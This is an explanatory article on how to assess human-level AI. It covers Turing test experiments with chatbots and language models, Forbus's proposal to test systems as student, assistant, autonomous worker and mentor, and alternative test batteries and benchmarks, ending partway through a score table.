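# Evaluating AI along an apprentice's path: a battery of tests for human-level AI in place of the Turing test

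## The Turing test and the search for a replacement

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can learn and perform a sufficiently broad range of human tasks at least as well as people do. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but cannot learn to keep a shop's accounts does not qualify. Researchers have long disagreed about how to tell when a machine has reached that level, or how far it still has to go. The best-known method is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Many researchers now think it is a poor measure. As one alternative, the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus proposed in 2016 that evaluators follow the way people enter a trade, testing a system first as a student, then as an assistant to a mentor, then as an autonomous worker, and finally as a mentor.

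### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper describes a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by sending them typed questions. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, and most experiments since then have followed that version, with one human witness, one machine witness and a judge.

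Turing's original standard for success compares two error rates, and he gave no pass mark. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. People often mistake this forecast for a pass mark.

Turing liked typed questions because they could cover almost any field of human activity while leaving out looks and voice. The interrogator may not ask for practical demonstrations, so they can ask how to wire a plug but can't watch anyone do it.

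In the last part of the same paper, Turing suggested writing a program to match a child's mind and then educating it, because writing one to match an adult mind looked like a huge labour. The experimenter would teach one such "child machine", "see how well it learns", then try another design and compare. Turing had built a simple one himself and taught it a few things using signals for reward and punishment, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success. He also thought that teaching could not rely on rewards and punishments alone, because they carry too little information, and that the teacher would need a language for giving the machine orders. This is an early form of testing by teaching, in which the experimenter compares machines by what they learn from instruction rather than by whether they can pass for people.

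### How machines have fared

For decades people built contests around the imitation game rather than the child machine. In June 2014 the University of Reading held one at the Royal Society in London, with 30 judges and five programs. Each judge had five five-minute sessions, chatting with a person and a program side by side. Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. The organisers announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (University of Reading, 2014) that a machine had passed the test for the first time.

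Their pass mark was anything above 30%, which is Turing's forecast turned into a criterion. The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* recalled the stricter original standard, under which judges must err as often with the machine as with a human player. The margin was thin even on the organisers' terms. Goostman fooled ten judges; nine would have been exactly 30%, and a fail. The same program had convinced 25% of judges in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012, according to the organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*

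The chatbot got this far largely by dodging questions. Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* includes an exchange in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has. It replied that the number was between two and four, perhaps three, and gave the same answer for an ant. Bennie Mols, a science writer who had been one of the 30 judges, objected in Communications of the ACM that the test is all-or-nothing, so it cannot measure progress.

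Researchers now test large language models and the agents built on them. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains that a large language model learns the statistical patterns of human language and uses them to predict the next word in a sequence. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Users steer it with a prompt, the text it receives before it responds. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's internal settings, so whatever a user teaches it in conversation lasts only as long as that text remains in its input, unless other software stores the text and supplies it again. An AI agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools. Software around the model lets it search the web, run code or edit files, returns the result of each action to it, and calls it again until it finishes or someone stops it. Besides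 explaining what is wrong with a spreadsheet, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the file, correct it and report what it changed.

Language models have done much better at the imitation game than Goostman did. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment first circulated in 2025. The experimenters recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, with some background about the game. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The experimenters included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were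 paying attention. They later ran a second experiment with new online workers, a fixed 15 minutes per game and a newer model, GPT-5.

The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human. At 50%, judges do no better than chance.

| System | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
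| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person nearly three times in four, more often than it needed to pass. They identified the real person 77% of the time against ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing.

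*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, failed a three-player game without a time limit. That left open the possibility that short games favor the machine. The 15-minute results are evidence against this, as is a study from Finland with no time limit. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) preregistered the prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, a language with far less training text than English. They also had the model write its own role prompt so that the experimenters' skill would not affect the result. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, so the model passed by the study's own criterion. With so few games, however, judges who were modestly better than chance could easily have produced the same figures. The software also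 gave the model the length of the human's answer, which may have helped it.

As of 2025, speech was harder for AI to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded short spoken conversations between volunteers and nine speech systems, then played them to 397 people online. Listeners judged the systems to be human in 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The systems were rated almost as highly as people for logic and for remembering what the speaker had said, but their flat rhythm and lack of hesitation or feeling revealed that they were machines.

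### What a pass measures

Two terms from testing theory help in interpreting these results. Validity is the degree to which a test supports the conclusion drawn from its score. A written driving exam may be a valid test of whether someone knows the rules of the road but a poor one of whether they can park. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated with other judges, teachers or tasks. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it is unreliable.

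ELIZA's score in the table is strong evidence that the test doesn't measure intelligence. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, a language model that can write essays and working code. GPT-4o was given only the short instruction, but this strengthens the point, because a few lines about slang and shyness can change a model's score by tens of percentage points without making it any more capable. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

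Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness not knowing something was among the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. The experimenters do not accept that the models won by simple tricks alone, since a machine in this design has to look more human than at least half of the real people it is compared with. That is a fair defence of the result as evidence of skilled imitation, but the result does not show that the same system could learn a job or complete one.

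The test also looks unreliable. LLaMa with its persona won 45% of games against student judges and 65% against online workers. The prompts differed slightly between the two groups, but Jones and Bergen also suggest that the students could use shared knowledge, such as campus lunch spots, to identify the machine. In Finland, the judges' beliefs about AI misled them. Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer in 23 judgements, only 2 of which were correct. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the outcome depends on the model, the prompt, what the judges share with the human witnesses and how well the judges understand AI. A machine that passes with one group of judges may therefore fail with another group or at another time.

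### From one test to several

Dissatisfaction with the Turing test became acute in 2014, well before language models passed it, after an announcement that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, responded by proposing a different test, in which a program would watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, offered to help set it up, and the two brought in the roboticist Manuela Veloso. They first wanted a single test to replace Turing's but soon gave that up because, Marcus recalled in Scientific American, intelligence has no single ultimate test any more than athletic ability does.

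About 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015 for a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The participants agreed unanimously that different kinds of intelligence need different tests, and Marcus spoke of a future "Turing Decathlon", according to Nautilus' *Goodbye, Turing Test; Bring on the Turing Decathlon*. Shortly before the meeting, Jia You reported in *Science* that the organisers hoped to narrow the proposals to three to five competitions and hold trials by early 2016. Barbara Grosz of Harvard proposed placing computers in working groups with people, for instance to draw up health care plans, and seeing whether the people forgot that a teammate was a machine.

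The organisers had in mind a battery, a set of separate tests given together, whose results form a profile or add up to a score. A school report with a mark for each subject is an example of a profile. In AI, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, combines nine language tasks, including judging grammar and recognising paraphrases, as *Beyond rating scales* describes. A battery can also test imitation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and estimating colours, and had 1,916 human judges try to tell the AI systems from the people.

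Marcus, Rossi and Veloso edited a special issue of *AI Magazine* in spring 2016, mostly from papers given at the workshop. Their introduction, *Beyond the Turing Test*, described intelligence as having many dimensions and the usual form of the Turing test as an exercise in deception. The proposals included school science exams, questions about stories and videos, puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, and building tasks for robots. Others concerned reading people's motives and making scientific discoveries.

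The pronoun puzzles were the first of the proposed tests to become an actual contest. In 2016 four programs attempted 60 of them, and the best got 58% right, far below the 90% the researchers considered a pass. Most of the other proposals also tested a single ability. Two articles argued for testing several dimensions of intelligence within one scheme. One proposed the I-athlon, a series of varied events with an overall score. The other, by Forbus, proposed tests ordered to follow an apprentice's career.

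## Forbus's proposal and its premises

Forbus, of Northwestern University, set out the apprentice's path in *Software Social Organisms* (2016), an article in the special issue on alternatives to the Turing test. He argued that building human-level AI amounts to learning how to build "software social organisms" that are smart enough. From this he inferred that no single test can measure progress, and that evaluators should look at how far a system can take part in human culture as an apprentice.

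The phrase sums up a research programme that was already more than ten years old. Forbus and Hinrichs's *Companion Cognitive Systems* (2004) described plans for software that people could treat as a collaborator. The Companion is a cognitive architecture, a general design for a mind that researchers can apply to many tasks without rebuilding it. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) still gave software social organisms as the project's main purpose.

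### What makes software a social organism

Forbus and Hinrichs give the clearest definition in *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2017). They describe systems that interact with people through natural means such as language and sketching, and that work and learn over long periods "as apprentices and collaborators, instead of as tools".

Forbus uses "organism" mainly to mean a self-sufficient system, one that would set its own learning goals and maintain itself. *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective* (2021) contrasts organisms with what it calls pipelines, systems that people design for a particular range of tasks and then have to maintain. When the tasks change, engineers decide what new data or knowledge the system needs and retune it. Forbus estimated that hundreds or thousands of engineers did this work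 for a large voice assistant such as Alexa.

Organisms also go on living from one task to the next. Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs (2008) pointed out that people sleep at night but don't forget everything by morning. They wanted a Companion to keep running between sessions, do "homework" that was too slow to do while a person waited, and gradually build models of its user and itself. One mundane obstacle was that working memory filled with facts that were no longer useful until the program crashed. A Companion could measure its free memory and clear it, but the researchers had no good theory of when it should. Nine years later, Forbus and Hinrichs still listed longevity as an open problem. Most cognitive architectures, including theirs, started up for an experiment and shut down when it ended.

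Forbus and Hinrichs want people to work with such a system as they would with a colleague or a sheepdog, whose mind they can't read directly. The reason is partly practical. In 2008 a Companion's starting knowledge came from a database with over 50,000 categories and several million facts. Forbus and colleagues expected that once the system had learned a large part of its knowledge by itself, inspecting it by hand would be hopeless as the only way of interacting with it.

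In its narrow sense, "social" describes software that communicates with people naturally and effectively, as in Northwestern Engineering's *From Submissive Sidekick to Powerful Partner*, a 2018 magazine feature about Forbus's work. The broad sense comes from psychology. Forbus and colleagues drew on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that people learn much of what they know from others in their culture, and that apprenticeship is especially important. They also cited Michael Tomasello, who studies how children and apes learn, for the idea that social behaviour drove the evolution of intelligence more than tool-making did. They presented this as a speculation shared by many researchers. Hinrichs and Forbus add in *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-Like Minds* that children learn rapidly by imitation and seem unique in their urge to help others.

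The broad sense of "social" matters more for testing. A system that is social only in the narrow sense could chat fluently with a carpenter all day without learning any carpentry, which would make it useless as an apprentice.

### The capacities an apprentice needs

In the 2016 article Forbus also analysed the "substrate capabilities" of social organisms, the basic capacities that make social life possible. His work with colleagues describes such capacities in engineering terms: the 2008 paper has seven design goals for Companions, and Hinrichs and Forbus propose a dozen elements of a human-like mind. These are the ones that bear most directly on apprenticeship:

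- Purposes: the system pursues goals, including goals about its own learning, and weighs them against each other.
- Natural communication: people can teach it with words and drawings, without knowing its internal code.
- A grasp of other minds: it can work out what the people around it know and want.
- Broad knowledge from the start, so that a teacher doesn't have to explain what a shop or a customer is.
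- Continual learning, during ordinary work and between jobs.
- Memory of particular events, so that last month's mistake comes to mind when a similar case turns up.
- Reflection: it can tell what it is doing and talk about it, which lets it explain where it is stuck.

Language-model agents already have some of these. They communicate well and know a great deal, but they are weaker at continual learning because they retain what a user teaches them only as stored text.

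Forbus's own designs are also based on the idea that analogy is central to human thought. Someone who has learned to start one car with a key will assume that a key starts the next car. A Companion reasons similarly by matching the corresponding parts of two situations and carrying over facts it has about the first but not the second. An evaluator who rejects this theory of how to build an apprentice can still use the apprentice's path, because mentors watch what a system learns and does, regardless of how it works inside.

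### The argument in four steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the case for the apprentice's path runs like this:

1. Human-level AI will be a sufficiently capable social organism.
2. Social organisms show their ability by taking part in a culture.
3. Apprenticeship is how people enter a role in a culture.
4. Evaluation should therefore follow an apprentice's path.

### Must human-level AI be social?

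The opening premise is the boldest because Forbus claims an equivalence. It's easy to see why he ties intelligence to social life, since most jobs involve other people and much professional know-how is never written down in textbooks. Forbus noted in 2021 that practitioners often pass on their strategies and tactics through apprenticeship and reflection on experience. A system that learned only from material its engineers had prepared would miss much of this.

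Language models make strict equivalence harder to defend, because they learn from an enormous written record of human culture without working beside the people who wrote it. Forbus could reply that the record is a social product, and that it leaves out whatever people never wrote down. Both points are fair, but they support a weaker claim, that some human tasks are hard to learn without dealing with people. Tests are needed to find out how many.

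The equivalence also has trouble in the other direction. A sheepdog is a social organism that learns from people and works with them, but it does not have human-level intelligence. The equivalence must rely on the words "sufficiently smart" to exclude it, but how smart a system is is exactly what an evaluator wants to measure.

Hinrichs and Forbus call purposeful behaviour the hallmark of any mind, but they admit that goal-seeking by itself may be little more than a feedback mechanism, which even a thermostat has. Human social drives are far richer, and intelligence may not produce them. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a post in a series on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the desire to be liked and admired depends on dedicated, genetically specified circuitry. The writer wants to understand such instincts, but does not necessarily want AI to seek status. If the argument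 is right, engineers could build a very capable system with no desire for approval.

Forbus's best answer is the modest goals that he and his colleagues gave Companions. In game-playing experiments, one part of the system monitors another and stops it if its learning doesn't seem to be converging. Other goals are to fill gaps in knowledge, which the system can do by experiment or, as the designers planned, by asking the user. An apprentice bookkeeper needs goals of this kind, but it has no obvious need to want the bookkeeper's admiration. Hinrichs and Forbus go further and make emotion a core element of a human-like mind, but by emotion they mean a quick appraisal of a situation that changes what the system tries next. For example, if the system solves a problem that at first looked too hard, it stores the problem in memory as one worth attempting. A designer could get the same effect in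 other ways, so this use of emotion is weak evidence that human-level AI must have feelings or drives like ours.

### Could a system do all the work and remain a tool?

Many people would be content with software that did every job well but was no more independent than a spreadsheet. Forbus's strongest reply concerns upkeep. His example is a personal assistant that adapts to its owner's work and private life, while the owner keeps all the data. No company could assign a team of engineers to each owner, so every assistant would have to maintain and adapt itself. On this view, software without that independence would still leave people the large job of keeping it useful.

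The reply shows that something has to do the upkeep, but not that the same system must do it. One AI agent might test and repair another while a third decides what both should learn, without any of them being an organism in Forbus's sense. He could answer that the group as a whole maintains itself and is therefore the organism. That seems reasonable, but an evaluator would then have to test the whole group, including any software that repairs it, because a score for a single model would cover only part of the apprentice.

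Another objection is that autonomy is the wrong goal. Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence for a Social World* argues that the goal of machines "as autonomous as humans" arose from a misunderstanding, because people are interdependent, and that a better goal is machines that work in tight interdependence with people. Forbus is closer to this view than the word "organism" suggests, since he wants collaborators. He told Northwestern Engineering that they should be able to play devil's advocate and point out flaws in a person's reasoning. The objection does give a good reason not to treat working alone as the highest stage of the path, since a bookkeeper who never asks the owner about an odd payment is more autonomous than one who does, but does the job less well.

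The proposal does not need to equate human-level AI with social organisms. By definition, human-level AI can learn a broad range of human tasks, many of which people teach one another and do together. Learning from people and working with them are therefore worth testing, whether the system is an organism, a tool or several tools.

### Does taking part in a culture show ability?

Participation in a trade is attractive as evidence because it draws on many abilities at once, and because the people involved have their own reasons to care whether the newcomer is any good. A restaurant, for example, decides whether to keep a cook based on the cook's work, not on whether the cook seems human.

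However, it can mislead in two ways. First, some abilities hardly show up in social life. Forbus's own example from 2021 is the model checker, a program that searches possible sequences of events in a software design and can find faults that appear only after more than 30 steps. It far exceeds human ability at this without taking part in social life. An evaluator who looked only at apprenticeship would miss it, and would need separate tests for such skills.

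Participation also depends on the people in the workshop. An experienced worker can give a newcomer interesting jobs or leave it to sweep the floor. Colleagues may fix a newcomer's mistakes because they like the newcomer, or refuse to explain anything because they fear for their jobs. A system's success therefore depends partly on the workshop, and an evaluator needs to test the system in several workshops to separate its ability from the workshop's influence.

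### How people enter a trade

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger gave the best-known account of learning through apprenticeship in *Situated Learning* (1991). They called the process "legitimate peripheral participation". Newcomers participate by doing real work that the group needs. Their participation is peripheral because their tasks are simple and carry little risk, and legitimate because the established members accept them as people who belong there. A trainee in a restaurant kitchen might spend the first weeks chopping onions. Customers eat those onions the same evening, so the work is productive, but a badly chopped onion is unlikely to ruin a meal. Meanwhile the trainee picks up the vocabulary, sees how the cooks organise a busy service, and gradually moves to more central tasks.

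On this account, learning is a change in what a person does within a group, and acquiring facts and rules is only part of it. This fits Forbus's emphasis on culture and helps explain what a written exam misses. For example, a trainee cook could pass a food hygiene test and still not know when to keep out of the head chef's way.

The premise is too strong as a claim about how all people enter all roles, since many learn a job mostly at school, or from a manual and a morning's orientation. Lave and Wenger also described how people learn, and a good way to learn isn't necessarily a good way to measure ability. Human training follows a certain order partly because people learn slowly, tire, and take years to build up general knowledge. An AI system may start with more book knowledge than its teacher and then fail at something any trainee would find obvious, so a stage that is easy for people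 could be hard for the machine, and vice versa.

There is still a practical case for the apprentice's order. Employers already know how to supervise trainees, there are human trainees to compare the system with, and a newcomer's early mistakes do little harm. These are good reasons to try the method, but they don't prove that it is the only sound one. Forbus's conclusion is more convincing as a research proposal than as a deduction.

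### The stages

Forbus's slides for a 2016 talk with the same title as the article list three stages. The system begins as a student, then becomes an assistant, and then works autonomously with periodic review. The slides also mention helping others. It makes sense to test this as a fourth, mentor stage, because someone who excels at a job may still teach it badly. Forbus evidently sees teaching as a use for such systems, since he told Northwestern Engineering that a one-on-one tutor able to motivate students and meet their particular needs "would be amazing".

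In bookkeeping for a small business, for example, the evaluator looks for different evidence at each stage. As a student, the system receives lessons on invoices and expenses, and the evaluator checks what it can do that it couldn't do before. As an assistant, it sorts the week's receipts while an experienced bookkeeper answers its questions and corrects its errors. The evaluator measures how much useful work gets done and how much of the bookkeeper's time it takes. At the autonomous stage, the system keeps the accounts for a month and reports back. The evaluator judges the quality of the books and whether the system raised the problems the owner needed to hear about. Finally, the system trains a new clerk, and the evaluator tests the clerk.

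The boundaries need not be sharp. Apprentices usually become autonomous gradually, and a system might handle invoices alone while it still needs close supervision on payroll.

### A different "apprenticeship learning"

Machine-learning researchers already use the term "apprenticeship learning" for something else. It usually refers to methods that infer an expert's goals from demonstrations. Suppose that engineers record a skilled driver. They assume that the driver is trying to keep some weighted sum high, such as

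*w*₁ × speed + *w*₂ × distance from other cars + *w*₃ × time spent in lane,

but they don't know the weights. An algorithm searches for weights under which the recorded driving scores better than the alternatives, then looks for a way of driving that scores well on the same sum.

In related methods, software learns what to do by watching an expert. In the simulations of *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images* (2014), "apprentice agents" observed an expert agent before acting on their own. Under the same conditions as the expert, all their actions were correct after about 200 steps. Under different conditions, the initial learning took about 300 steps, and about 90% of their actions were correct.

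These are ways to train a system, whereas Forbus proposes an order in which to test one, however its makers trained it. His apprentices also learn from more than demonstrations. A learner who has only recordings of an expert must guess why a payment belongs under repairs, but a mentor can explain the reason to an apprentice, who can then ask about the next payment.

### Making the test easier or harder

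Each stage can be easy or demanding, since a system counts as an assistant whether it helps with one simple chore or helps a surgeon. Forbus's slides list five dimensions along which an evaluator can scale the test: the modalities of communication, the system's starting knowledge, the level of domain knowledge it has to reach, the range of tasks, and its ability to learn. The table applies them to the bookkeeper, with illustrative settings.

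| Dimension | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Modalities | Typed sentences in simplified English | Ordinary speech, handwritten notes and a finger pointing at a receipt |
| Starting knowledge | A prepared set of accounting concepts and solved examples | The general knowledge of someone who has just left school |
| Level of domain knowledge | The test at the end of a beginners' course | The knowledge of a qualified accountant |
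| Range of tasks | Matching invoices to payments | Invoices, payroll, tax and a dispute with a supplier |
| Learning ability | Fifty corrected examples for each new rule | One explanation, which the system still applies correctly a month later |

A system could do well at the low settings and still be of little use to a shop, whereas even a mediocre result at the high settings would be impressive. A score therefore means little unless the evaluator reports the settings with it. Researchers could also advance along one dimension at a time, for example by keeping the beginners' course but replacing typed English with speech.

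Forbus describes the levels of knowledge as "human-normed", which means that the scale is based on what people know at a given point in their education or career. For example, a score of 83% correct can be turned into a human-normed result, such as "as good as a second-year trainee", only after someone finds out how trainees do on the same items.

Starting knowledge is the trickiest of the five, because giving a system more of it makes the test easier, but allowing none would be unfair. Companions begin with a large knowledge base, which their designers treat as an approximation of what a person brings to a new task. Forbus and Hinrichs roughly estimate that a Companion would need at least 45 million examples, sorted into at least 2 million pools, one for each concept, to approximate a reasonable fraction of what a college graduate knows. A tutor who presented one example a minute for eight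 hours every day would take about 257 years to present them all. A system must therefore begin with a great deal of knowledge or gather most of it without a teacher, and a test of apprenticeship can cover only what the system adds to that.

It is hard to describe what a language model knows before it is taught, since its training text probably includes many bookkeeping manuals. A correct answer about depreciation may show what the model had already read rather than what it was taught. The evaluator can avoid this problem by teaching something new, such as a filing rule that the shop invented last week.

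The five dimensions specify what an evaluator should vary, but not how to score the results or combine the scores. The blog post *measuring current and future state of ai* (2016) made much the same criticism of Forbus's talk when it was new, and asked for more detail on measurement.

### No adjustments behind the scenes

The slides also require that AI experts not keep adjusting the system's internals at any stage, because the test would then measure the experts' work. If an engineer rewrites an AI apprentice bookkeeper's filing procedure overnight after it misfiles a receipt, its improvement the next morning doesn't show whether it can learn. Forbus told Northwestern Engineering in 2018 that the new systems would involve "no human fiddling behind the scenes".

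The bookkeeper may teach the system by explaining, demonstrating and correcting, just as with a human trainee. Experts may build the system and give it its starting knowledge before the test begins. Some changes during the test are harder to classify, such as rewording the standing instructions that a language-model agent receives before each job, or deleting a misleading note from its stored memory. Small changes like these can matter a great deal, as the persona prompts did in the Turing test experiments. A workable rule would let the mentor do anything that an ordinary employer could do in plain language, and treat any change by a specialist as the start of a new trial. Under this rule, if the developer replaces the model with a newer version halfway through, the evaluator has a separate, shorter record for each version.

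The condition is hard to meet, even for Forbus's own systems. In 2017 he and Hinrichs wrote that it was quite challenging to keep a system learning robustly and performing accurately over long periods, even when people could inspect its internals. A system left alone for months may also learn something harmful. Forbus's condition doesn't forbid people to inspect the system's internals for safety or to shut it down. But if specialists have to repair the system, the evaluator should record that it needed their help.

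## One test, a fixed battery or a staged one

Forbus repeated in 2021 that no single test will do, and pointed out that psychometricians, who measure mental abilities, had long ago given up on a single test of human intelligence. One argument for his view is that a single test can't show breadth and adaptability, and another is that developers can game it. These two problems call for different remedies.

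### Breadth and adaptability

AI systems can master a hard test within months without it being clear that they have reached human level. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how efficiently AI systems acquire new skills. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% in spring 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the latter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

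That month Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means human-level AI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) replied that Huang had specified no definition or test, and that no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can adapt to new puzzle games, but little evidence that it could calm an angry supplier or remember next month how a shop files its receipts.

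*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) notes that people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others. Someone who does brilliantly at unfamiliar puzzles, for example, will probably do well at other mental tasks. This is why an employer can learn a lot about an applicant from a short test. The abilities of AI systems are much more uneven, so an evaluator can't safely infer one from another and has to measure more of them.

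### Gaming and contamination

Gaming a test means raising the score without gaining the ability the test is supposed to measure. Forbus gives an example from reading comprehension, where researchers like multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark. Some systems picked the right answers almost as well without seeing the questions, by exploiting statistical links between the words in the text and those in the answers.

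A related problem is contamination, which occurs when a test's questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so that the model may remember the answers. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *A Definition of AGI* that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers this way. They advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or ask similar but different ones.

Engineers can also build knowledge of a test into the software around a model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, warns that an agent whose makers know the public games could score 100% on them. In its experiments, hand-built strategies worked on games the engineers had seen but not on unseen ones. ARC Prize therefore publishes some games only as a demonstration and uses others for its official scores.

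Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem of gaming, since a developer can prepare for twenty known tests as well as for one, though at greater expense. A good battery needs new questions to counter gaming, and a wide range of them so that it doesn't test too narrowly.

### Could a free judge test everything?

Open questioning seems to make a test both broad and hard to prepare for. A judge who may ask anything can move from tax law to bedtime stories, or teach the machine a newly invented card game and then play it. Developers can't train a model on questions nobody has thought of yet, and the judge can follow up on any answer that seems evasive. On this view, the Turing test already tests everything, especially if judges grade how well the machine answers and ignore whether it seems human.

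This is a good defence of what conversation can cover, but it is less convincing about what judges do in practice, since those in Jones and Bergen's experiment mostly made small talk. Organisers could hire expert judges and give them more time, but even a full day of questions would cover only a small sample of what people can do. A single sitting also can't show whether the machine will still be able to play the card game in a month.

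The results would also be difficult to compare. Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016), in *I-athlon*, object that in an unrestricted conversation it is hard to know how much each success or failure matters. If the machine explains depreciation perfectly and then muddles the rules of the card game, one judge may fail it for the mistake and another may overlook it. If next year's judge asks about different things, nobody can tell from the two verdicts whether the machines have improved.

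A careful judge could prepare questions in several fields, mark the answers against a standard and come back a month later, but that would be a battery of tests with one examiner. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's proposed Turing-AGI Test goes in this direction by having the judge set several days of work. The defence shows that a single format can contain many tests, but it doesn't show that one test is enough.

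### The I-athlon

Adams, Banavar and Campbell worked at IBM, where Campbell had helped build Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They modelled their battery on the Olympic decathlon, which an athlete can win on total points even if specialists would beat them in every event. They suggested about twenty events, including understanding diagrams, planning, translation and predicting how physical objects will behave.

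In each event, one program would create the tests and another would mark them. For a block-stacking event, the first program might vary the number and shape of the blocks, add wind or an earthquake, and set a height for the tower to reach. The second would check whether the tower reached it. Each test would come from a starting number, called a seed, so other researchers could regenerate the same test and try another system on it.

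The results would go onto a common five-level scale. Large numbers of people would take the tests online to define the first four levels, and the fifth would mean performance clearly above the best human level. A standard formula would then combine the levels into a total. The scale would let researchers see a system improve from level two to level three at planning even if it was still far from matching an expert, which they could not see from a pass-or-fail test.

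Adams and colleagues worried about what they called a switch system, a bundle of narrow programs with a switch that selects the right one for each event, so they made each event test a few abilities in combination. This is only a partial defence, because a developer who knows an event's format can write a narrow program for that combination too, even if the individual puzzles are new.

Automatic marking also restricts what the events can test. In the collaboration event, the contestant reads descriptions of several agents with different skills and explains how they could reach a goal together, but it doesn't work with any of them. In the learning event, it reads documents and answers questions about them. A would-be bookkeeper could excel at both events and still interrupt the shop's owner too often.

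### Batteries based on human abilities

Forbus's 2021 chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposed a battery with four parts: learning, knowledge, reasoning and agency. He wanted AI researchers to design it with psychometricians, who know how to get reliable results over time from something as complicated as a person.

The learning part would have separate tests for perception, procedures and concepts. Some would compare the order in which a system's ideas develop with the order in children or students, to help ensure that its half-formed ideas make sense to the people working with it. The reasoning part would include turning an everyday problem into technical terms, as an engineer does when a customer complains of a rattle. Forbus thought that agency, a system's ability to manage its own operation and learning over long periods, would be extraordinarily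 difficult to test. As an approximation, he suggested a series of varied problems of increasing difficulty. He admitted that the four parts were incomplete, since evaluators would also need to assess language and vision. He pointed to German vocational examinations as a source of methods.

The chapter was part of an OECD project on AI and skills that later produced the OECD AI Capability Indicators (2025). These describe AI on nine scales, including language, social interaction, creativity and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, the highest of which represents full human ability. The indicators summarise existing evidence in terms policymakers can understand, without introducing a new test.

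Hendrycks and colleagues stay closer to tests of human intelligence. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together across people. The battery covers ten areas of ability, each worth 10 points. It specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can grade a system by hand and use the best tests available at the time.

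| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
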